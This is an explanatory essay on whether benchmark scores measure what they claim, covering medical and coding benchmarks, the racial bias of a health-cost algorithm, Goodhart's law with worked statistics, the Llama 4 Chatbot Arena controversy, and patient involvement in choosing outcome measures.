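Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests on a new benchmark. If it fails both, it is probably measuring general progress under a new name. Makers can't use these tests to judge a benchmark for a concept that no existing benchmark covers, because there is no reason to expect scores on the others to predict scores on it, so they need a result from outside the leaderboard.

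### Exam scores and medical decisions

MedQA, a popular benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared it with patient records from a large academic medical center. Each correct answer was a drug or diagnosis, and for each question they found ten patients whose doctor had written it in their care plan. They then tested whether seven models could make the same decisions without answer options.

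The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The last is calculated from them and gives the model's score on patient cases whose matching MedQA question it got wrong. It equals (r − aα)/(1 − a), where a is the MedQA score, r is the score on all patient cases, and α is the score on cases whose matching question the model got right.

| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases whose question it got right | Cases whose question it got wrong |
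|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

MedQA scores were no help in choosing a model here. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, and Llama 3, which came sixth on MedQA, did best on the patient cases. But seven models are too few to settle the matter, and GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer when working from real notes.

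Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on MedQA is weak evidence of how a model will do on similar real cases, since the third column is not much higher than the second. But the second column includes the cases in the third, so it is fairer to compare the third with the fourth. Four of the models were more than twice as likely to handle a case correctly if they had answered the matching question correctly. For those models, the exam was a fair guide to which topics they could handle, though not to which model was best.

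One likely reason for the lower scores on patient cases is that real notes mention far more medical concepts than exam questions, which include only what is needed for the answer. Compared with the hospital's notes, MedQA also deals proportionally more with diagnosis and less with treatment.

Tests that use medical records still leave out the person asking for help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public consult a model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

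The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response and listing the conditions they had considered, which gave 600 answers per group.

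When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

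In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

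More information got lost when people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and people listed 1.33. Some of the drop may be because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a right answer. But only 38.7% of the conditions people listed were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

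Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how well people using the models did in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored under 20%.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who relied on these simulations would have overestimated how well the system worked with real people and tried to fix the wrong problems.

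The study is limited because its participants weren't ill or frightened and its 2024 models are much weaker than current ones. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with identifying conditions, since the models alone already did this correctly in 95% of cases, but it might have helped with choosing a response, which they got right in only 56%. Newer models may also be better at asking about missing symptoms, but only another study with real people can show whether they are.

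*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports similar disappointments in many of 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering. A collection of cases like this shows that systems with high scores can fail to produce useful results, but not how often this happens.

### Coding scores and finished work

In some settings, stronger models clearly help people work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 300 professional translators on 1,800 tasks, which they completed with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training computation made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. A second experiment, reported under the same main title (Merali, 2025), gave tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts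 and managers. Each year of progress in models cut the time they needed by 8%, although the gains were smaller for tasks that required the model to use software tools.

These results are the best evidence that scores predict usefulness, but they are indirect. Merali predicted productivity from training computation and model progress, which tend to rise with benchmark scores, not from the scores themselves. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adjusts existing benchmarks to predict preferences between models, and the adjusted versions also worked for larger models not used in the adjustment. However, a preferred model doesn't necessarily get more work done.

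*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the temporary suspension of a model to compare coding scores with real work. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The same programmers therefore lost a higher-scoring model and later got it back, for reasons unrelated to their work.

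Hua followed 297 of these programmers on GitHub, a site where people share and develop software. Programmers there propose changes to a project in "pull requests", and someone with authority over the project merges the ones they accept into the code. Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. To account for anything that affected everyone at the time, Hua compared these programmers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5.

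Access to Fable 5 raised the share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect may be zero. Hua also looked at programmers who switched to a newer model after five other releases in 2026. Their share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Across six releases, programmers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to 10.2%).

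The title claims more than this evidence can support, because the share of pull requests merged had almost no room to rise. Before the upgrades, programmers already got about 95% of their pull requests merged, and 84% of programmers got all of theirs merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If the better model saved an hour or produced cleaner code, the share wouldn't change. The weekly count has no upper limit, but its interval doesn't rule out a 10% gain, which most employers would welcome.

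Hua looked at some outcomes with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour and passing automated checks, and found no clear gains either. The data are therefore evidence against a large improvement in this kind of work, but not against a modest one.

Hua's main explanation is that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. Under the simplest item response equation, a model that gains one unit of ability goes from 50% to 73% on tasks at its original level, but only from 95% to 98% on tasks three units easier. An 11-point lead on a hard benchmark could therefore be real and still make little difference to someone whose tasks are easy. The lead would matter more to someone who had held back harder tasks because the older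 model failed at them.

The hospital's team should therefore choose an outcome that leaves room for improvement, and have someone other than the model's user judge it. The team could rotate four models among the same clinicians while a second clinician counts how often each model misses something in a patient's history. It would be encouraging if the memory test ranked the models in the same order as those counts, from fewest misses to most, though a test that measured nothing would match that order by chance one time in 24.

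## How a proxy comes apart from what it stands for

Even if the memory test ranks the four models correctly, it could mislead the hospital in two ways. It may have been wrong from the start for some patients, such as those who describe their symptoms in a second language, while good results for everyone else hide the problem. Or it may work well only until developers start tuning their models to it.

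### Health costs as a measure of health needs

Many American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to predict which patients will need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

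The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients of one large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had been diagnosed with an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Medical tests also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

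Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by swapping White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but a better algorithm wouldn't necessarily select the same patients, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict and never brought in sicker White patients from below the cutoff.

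The disparity came from the algorithm's *label*, the recorded quantity it learned to predict. Its developers wanted to predict health needs, but they chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. This was reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more to treat. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is also available in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

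The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with costs would have found almost no racial bias. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. The algorithm therefore correctly predicted lower costs for a Black patient than for an equally sick White patient, and the lower score that resulted gave the Black patient lower priority for the program.

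The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed this. More accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed it either. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending may be lower because poorer patients, even with insurance, can struggle to get time off work, childcare or transport, and because some Black patients receive worse treatment from doctors or trust them less.

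To test how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns show how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black share of the top 3% |
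|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The top group's share of avoidable costs fell only slightly, from 18.7% to 18.2%. Avoidable costs matter most here because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies.

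Doctors made the final decisions about many patients but corrected only a small part of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been selected.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

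The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model for predicting strokes that had this problem. Some of its best predictors were accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which don't cause strokes. The records showed only strokes that doctors had diagnosed and billed for, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. The 84% improvement may therefore not account for undiagnosed illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

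### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Health costs failed as a proxy without anyone manipulating them, but other proxies work until someone tries to control them. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to limit inflation by setting targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

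*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from what it stands for. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for error, because a high score is usually partly due to luck or something irrelevant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

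In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings no longer indicate how much damage to expect. Similarly, more detail may improve ordinary answers, but a model trained to add as much detail as possible can produce unreadable ones.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A developer who rewards length would then get longer answers that are no more informative.

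In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. According to a popular story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With benchmarks, these people are usually developers who want a high rank.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant misses the point of Goodhart's law, because it is only the error that any imperfect measure has. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the effect still matters to anyone who picks the top model on a leaderboard, and it is simple to calculate.

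### How much to discount a high score

Let G be a model's true quality (the goal), M its score, and E the error, so that

M = G + E.

Measure each from its average, so that all three average zero. Suppose G and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b. The best estimate of G for a model with score m is then some fixed fraction k of m. The right k leaves a remainder, G − kM, that is uncorrelated with the score, since otherwise the score could still improve the estimate. The covariance of G and M is a, because the error is unrelated to the goal, and the variance of M is a + b. So

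Cov(G − kM, M) = a − k(a + b) = 0,

which gives k = a/(a + b), and

E[G | M = m] = [a / (a + b)] × m.

The expected value of the goal is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the variance. If the goal and the error both have variance 1, the goal's share is 50%, so a score of 2 implies an expected value of 1. If the error's variance is 0.25 instead, the goal's share is 1/1.25, or 80%, and the expected value is 1.6.

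Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision here, since a higher score always means a higher expected value of the goal, but the buyer shouldn't expect the model to be as good as its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* therefore treats this as the easiest variant to beat. Knowing b is harder, because repeating a test shows how much scores vary by luck, but not how much they depend on irrelevant skills such as formatting.

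The equation also shows why the health-cost proxy needed a different remedy. Suppose two groups are alike except that one group's errors average −d instead of zero. The expected goal for its members is [a/(a + b)] × (m + d). With equal variances and d = 1, they are on average half a unit sicker than other patients with the same score. Discounting everyone's scores by the same fraction does not remove that gap.

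### When the highest scores are mostly error

The result changes if the error is related to the goal or takes extreme values more often than a normal distribution allows. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to the goal as one selects for higher and higher scores. They define four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the required score rises |
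|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

In the normal case above, models that pass a very high threshold are still better on average than those that don't, but their scores are too close together to be much help in identifying the best of them.

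Now let the goal and the error have covariance c. The expected goal becomes

E[G | M = m] = [(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)] × m.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a score of 2 implies a goal value of 1.6 when c = 0. If better models also tend to have more favorable errors, with c = 0.25, the same score implies about 1.43, because error accounts for more of a high score. If c = −0.25, it implies 2, because a good model has to overcome unfavorable errors to score that high.

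Majka and El-Mhamdi assume here that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a higher score can predict a worse result on the goal. Suppose a judge rewards a confident style, style varies far more than accuracy, and the most confident models tend to be the least accurate. If accuracy (the goal) has variance a = 1, style (the error) has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5, then a score of 2 implies an expected accuracy of −0.5, which is worse than average.

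Errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Leaked test items could have roughly this effect if most models gained little from them and a few gained a lot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. The expected value of the goal then falls back toward its average, so pushing the score higher does nothing for the goal. This effect is known as weak Goodhart, and it gets worse as the error's tail gets heavier.

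Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of strong Goodhart by linking large errors to low goals. The goal averages 1, and the probability density of a large error x is proportional to 1/xᵇ, where b is now a number that sets how heavy the tail is. If the smallest possible error is 1, the expected goal for scores above a high threshold m is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ 1 / mᵇ⁻¹.

For scores above 40, that is 1/1,600 when b = 3 and 1/64,000 when b = 4. A higher b means a lighter tail, so in this example a lighter tail makes the outcome worse, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. When the tail is lighter here, an error of a given size occurs only with an even lower goal.

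The example shows that strong Goodhart is possible, but not that it is common. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice. Most benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so their errors can't grow without limit. The very highest scores deserve the closest examination, because unusual errors are concentrated there.

### Targets in hospitals, schools and banks

Thomas and Uminsky collect cases in which people met a target without achieving its purpose. In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals canceled operations to move staff to the emergency department, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that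 time. Some of the gap may come from patients misremembering their wait or counting from an earlier point than the hospital does, but 21 percentage points is a lot to explain that way.

Several American states judged teachers by their students' test scores, and some teachers and principals altered the answers. This could make it look as if the next year's teacher had made the students worse. The bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a long-term relationship, and put its employees under such intense pressure to raise it that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Google once took longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier, but a former YouTube engineer has said this rewarded conspiracy theories, since people who distrust other media keep watching.

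Software can fail in a similar way without anyone cheating. Essay-grading programs used in at least 22 American states score essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, so computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words gets good grades. A person would notice the gibberish at once, but the programs don't measure whether an essay makes sense.

### Tuning to a leaderboard

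AI developers have a strong incentive to do well on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version of one of them, Maverick, took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. But Meta had customized that version to appeal to voters, and it wasn't the one people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that the customized version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

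LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reprinted. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one "experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*.

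*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem went beyond one model. Meta had tested 27 variants privately on the Arena in the month before the release, and Google had tested 10 between January and March. Developers could publish their preferred variant's score and withhold the rest. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

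Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the scores come from identical copies of a model. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 11 points. On average, the highest score will be about 22 points above the model's true level. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

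In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the margins of error for those two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also said that Singh and colleagues' simulation, which appeared to show gains of 100 points or more, depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Their paper reports the simulation's results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise an even chance of winning to 51.6%, and it said that even this gain disappears as new votes come in.

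LMArena is probably right that luck alone gives developers only a small and temporary advantage. But variants may also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the most popular one. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena considers it good when testing helps developers find their best model, and it is good if the goal is to please the Arena's voters. But if their votes are a proxy for usefulness, a developer with 27 variants may simply find the one with the most appealing style.

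Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the Arena. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena, and compared each with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the benefit didn't extend to general knowledge.

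LMArena objected that a model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show for certain how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but that correlation may break down once someone trains for it. The MMLU scores don't settle the matter either, because practice at answering people's questions could make a model more useful without teaching it more facts.

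Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address developers' ability to choose the best of dozens of scores. In its longer reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several variants. If a developer tests more than 10 at once, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but not for a model tuned to do well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish the scores of every variant, which would at least show how many a developer tried to get a high rank.

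### How to notice each failure

To find a proxy that is wrong for some people, an evaluator can take people with the same score and compare them on something closer to the goal. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, Obermeyer and colleagues look for

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

H must not be the label itself. The algorithm passed this check when H measured costs and failed when H measured illnesses. The evaluator can also list everything that has to happen before a need appears in the data. A sick person has to notice a symptom, reach a doctor, be believed and get the right test, and some groups may drop out more often at any of these steps.

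When a proxy fails because people aim at it, the failure usually shows over time. Scores rise after the proxy becomes a target while other measures of the same goal stay flat, or results bunch just above a threshold. Scores may also drop on new items, or when someone tests a model's released version instead of the one its developer submitted. To make these signs easier to find, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audits, its leak checks, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of items.

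Using several metrics also helps, because it is harder to game them all at once. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing them to a single score, and recommend combining them with people's own accounts and involving those most affected. Patients' accounts cast doubt on the English waiting times, since patients know about the hours they spend in the ambulance whether or not the hospital counts them.

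Individual complaints probably wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the health-cost algorithm, though. A patient who wasn't offered a place couldn't know that a healthier patient with a similar score had been offered one. Reports can reveal a failure like that only if someone asks everyone the same questions and compares the answers between groups. The hospital's team could ask every patient whether the model forgot something they had told it, then compare the answers with the second clinician's counts, separately for native and non-native speakers. If non-native speakers report many more lapses than the clinician found, the team should start by rereading their conversations.

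## Whether affected people should help choose the measure

So far the hospital's patients have only answered a question that the team wrote. They could also help decide what counts as forgetting, which lapses matter most, and whether memory is the right thing to test. Four main arguments support giving this role to an affected community, meaning people who share an identity or situation and stand to gain or lose from a system or from how others measure it. Some require only that the team listen to the patients before making the decision, while others support giving them part of it.

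### What patients knew about fatigue

The most practical argument concerns knowledge:

1. A measure that leaves out an important part of a concept is a poor measure of it.
2. People who live with a condition, or with a system's mistakes, know about parts of the concept that designers miss.
3. Designers often fail to learn this, or to act on it, unless those people help choose the measure.
4. Therefore, those people should help choose it.

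Arthritis researchers have also had to agree on what to measure. In the early 1990s, an international group called OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) helped establish a "core set" of seven outcomes for clinical trials in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints. The set covered tender joints, swollen joints, pain, disability, a blood test for inflammation, and overall ratings by the patient and the doctor, but it did not include fatigue.

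Doctors knew that people with these diseases got tired. Delegates at a 1996 OMERACT meeting listed fatigue among the major concerns, but nothing came of it until 2002, when the group first invited patients. Kirwan, Newman and colleagues (2009) recount in *Patient Perspective on Outcomes in Rheumatology* that 11 patients from seven countries joined a workshop and made it clear that at least some patients also cared about wellbeing, fatigue and disturbed sleep. Besides noticing a missing outcome, the patients corrected a misunderstanding of what "fatigue" meant. When another delegate remarked that everybody gets tired, a patient objected that the fatigue patients felt was nothing like ordinary tiredness.

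Researchers then had to find out whether fatigue was worth measuring. Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, report what they presented at the 2006 meeting. They had found 23 fatigue scales in use across 71 studies, and six had adequate evidence of meeting OMERACT's standards. They also tested whether fatigue added anything to the existing outcomes. For each outcome i, they calculated Rᵢ², the share of its variation that the other outcomes could explain. If the others explained more than about 90% of the variation in fatigue, measuring it would be redundant. If they explained almost none, fatigue might not be part of the disease at all. They then compared the unexplained parts:

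Uᵢ = (1 − Rᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼ²).

In the largest dataset, from 1,043 trial patients, U was 13% for fatigue, 11% for tender joints and 5% for pain. In two much smaller studies, U for fatigue was 22% and 27%. By this test, fatigue contributed about as much separate information as the outcomes doctors had chosen.

The test has a weakness, because random error also counts as unexplained variation. When 12 patients rated their fatigue twice before starting treatment, the two sets correlated at only 0.65, so some of fatigue's separate contribution may be noise. But fatigue also responded to treatment, which noise wouldn't do. In 49 patients who took drugs that block an inflammatory protein, fatigue improved by an average of 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for disability and 1.37 for pain.

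At the end of the meeting, 89% of voters agreed that trials should measure fatigue "whenever possible", in addition to the core set. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, go slightly further than the vote by saying that fatigue has joined the core set. They add that trials now measure it widely. Ordinary clinics have changed less, and *Assessing fatigue in women over 50 years with rheumatoid arthritis* notes that there is still no clear recommendation on whether doctors should assess fatigue systematically.

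A skeptic could accept all of this and still see no reason to give patients a vote. Researchers could have learned about fatigue by interviewing patients and then chosen the outcomes themselves. Patients also can't see some faults, such as the one Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health-cost algorithm.

The best reply is that the information was available for six years after 1996 but had little effect until people who cared about it attended. The conference wasn't unusual. *Which patient-reported outcomes do rheumatology patients find important to track digitally* cites a survey in which patients and health professionals agreed that pain, stiffness and physical function were important, but professionals largely overlooked fatigue, perhaps because they could do less about it. We can't rule out that interest in fatigue would have grown after 2002 anyway, because there was no OMERACT without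 patients to compare. Still, the case is reasonable evidence for including patients when a group decides what to measure.

It is not evidence that patients should also do the statistics. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, propose a division of labor in which every group can comment on every stage, but each contributes most where it knows most:

| Group | What its members know | Where this helps most |
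|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, especially people who use a service | What it is like to live in the situation (lived expertise) | Defining the concept, and judging how the questions work for those who answer them |
| Researchers | Theories of the concept and methods of measurement | Defining the concept and building the scale |
| Policymakers and service providers | How measures work in real institutions | Putting the measure into practice |

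Knowledge can't settle every disagreement, though. Kirwan, Newman and colleagues considered creating a separate "patient core set" and described three ways it might relate to the doctors' set. The two sets might be different descriptions of the same disease. The patients' set might cover health more broadly. Or patients might want a description of the disease's effects on their lives rather than of the disease itself. For example, they might value a treatment that made their symptoms more predictable even if it didn't reduce the total amount of disease. Patients and doctors can settle their differences with evidence if both sets describe the same disease, but not if they want to measure different things.

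### Who should make the value judgments

Disagreements like this are common with *thick concepts*, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Alexandrova and Fabian's main example is wellbeing. To say that someone is doing well is to describe their life and also to approve of it. They use a definition by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, which has three conditions: facts guide how people apply the concept, applying it supports conclusions about what ought to happen, and people's interests and values determine which things it covers. Their argument for involving the people affected is about legitimacy:

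1. To define a thick concept, someone has to make a value judgment that the evidence doesn't settle.
2. If the resulting measure guides policy, that judgment gives its maker power over other people's lives.
3. Such power has to be legitimate, and expertise in measurement doesn't make it so.
4. Therefore, the people whose lives the measure may change should have a say in the definition.

Alexandrova and Fabian think a researcher who works with a thick concept has three options. One is to turn it into a technical term. Newton's "mass" may not be what most people mean by the word, but it was so useful in physics that this hardly matters. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a similar approach to evaluative words. A biologist can report that an animal is anemic, according to an agreed definition, without judging whether anemia is bad. An AI laboratory would be doing the same if it announced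 that it used "bias" to mean only a certain score.

Researchers can also make the value judgment themselves and defend it openly. Some psychologists, for instance, argue that a good society is one that makes its citizens happy, and evaluate policies accordingly. The remaining option is to settle the definition through a legitimate political process that takes account of the judgments of those affected. This might be a national consultation, a series of interviews, or a working group like the one Alexandrova and Fabian set up with the British charity Turn2us.

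Alexandrova and Fabian don't insist on a political process in every case. They accept a technical term in highly theoretical research that is far from any application, and they let researchers make the judgment themselves when the exact definition doesn't matter, for instance because an effect appears under every plausible definition. But they object to both approaches when the research is close to policy or law. They think scientists who retreat to a technical term neglect their responsibility to anticipate how others might misuse their work, and scientists who impose their own values risk coercing people.

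In one of their examples, economists in the UK identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioral therapy as the most cost-effective policy. A government that took this advice might redirect welfare spending, or even require unemployed people to have therapy to receive benefits. Those people would live with the consequences of a definition of wellbeing they had no part in choosing.

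Defenders of life satisfaction say that their measure is already democratic, because people can rate their lives by whatever they consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian answer that, although people supply the ratings, nobody asked them whether a rating from 1 to 10 is a fair way to represent their wellbeing.

### How many benchmarks the argument covers

Anderson applied her definition to intelligence, so the legitimacy argument may apply to some tests of ability as well as to tests of fairness. Fairness clearly meets all three conditions. Facts about a model's loan decisions help determine whether it is fair, somebody ought to fix an unfair model, and the unfair cases are grouped together because they harm people's interests. Arithmetic hardly qualifies, because people's values don't affect whether 7 × 8 is 56, even if a bank wants a model that multiplies correctly.

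"Intelligent" is usually a term of praise, and which abilities count as intelligence, and how much, depends partly on what a society admires. The same is true to a lesser extent of "reasoning". Someone who averages scores for logic, math and planning has to decide how much weight to give each, and a person who needs help organizing their care might give planning far more weight than a mathematician would.

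But whether a concept is thick doesn't determine which decisions need outside input. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls a choice value-laden if the evidence leaves it open and it has morally significant consequences. Measuring even a purely descriptive concept can involve such choices. For example, carbon emissions from making a product can count toward the country that produced it or the one that consumed it, and the choice affects which country people hold responsible.

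This test is more useful to a benchmark maker because it applies to one decision at a time. Memory isn't a very thick concept, but the hospital's team still has to decide whether forgetting an allergy counts the same as forgetting a patient's preferred name. Patients have a good claim to a say in that decision, but much less of a claim to help choose the file format, even if the benchmark measures fairness.

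### The affected group or the whole public

Even if a definition needs a legitimate process, it doesn't follow that the most affected people should have a special role in it. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder argues for using the values of the public as a whole, or of its elected representatives. As Ohnesorge describes the position, scientists who adapt their choices to particular groups risk losing the trust of everyone else. Schroeder makes exceptions for explicitly antidemocratic values such as racism. He would have economists make egalitarian choices when they measure quality of life, because he thinks most citizens hold egalitarian views about health.

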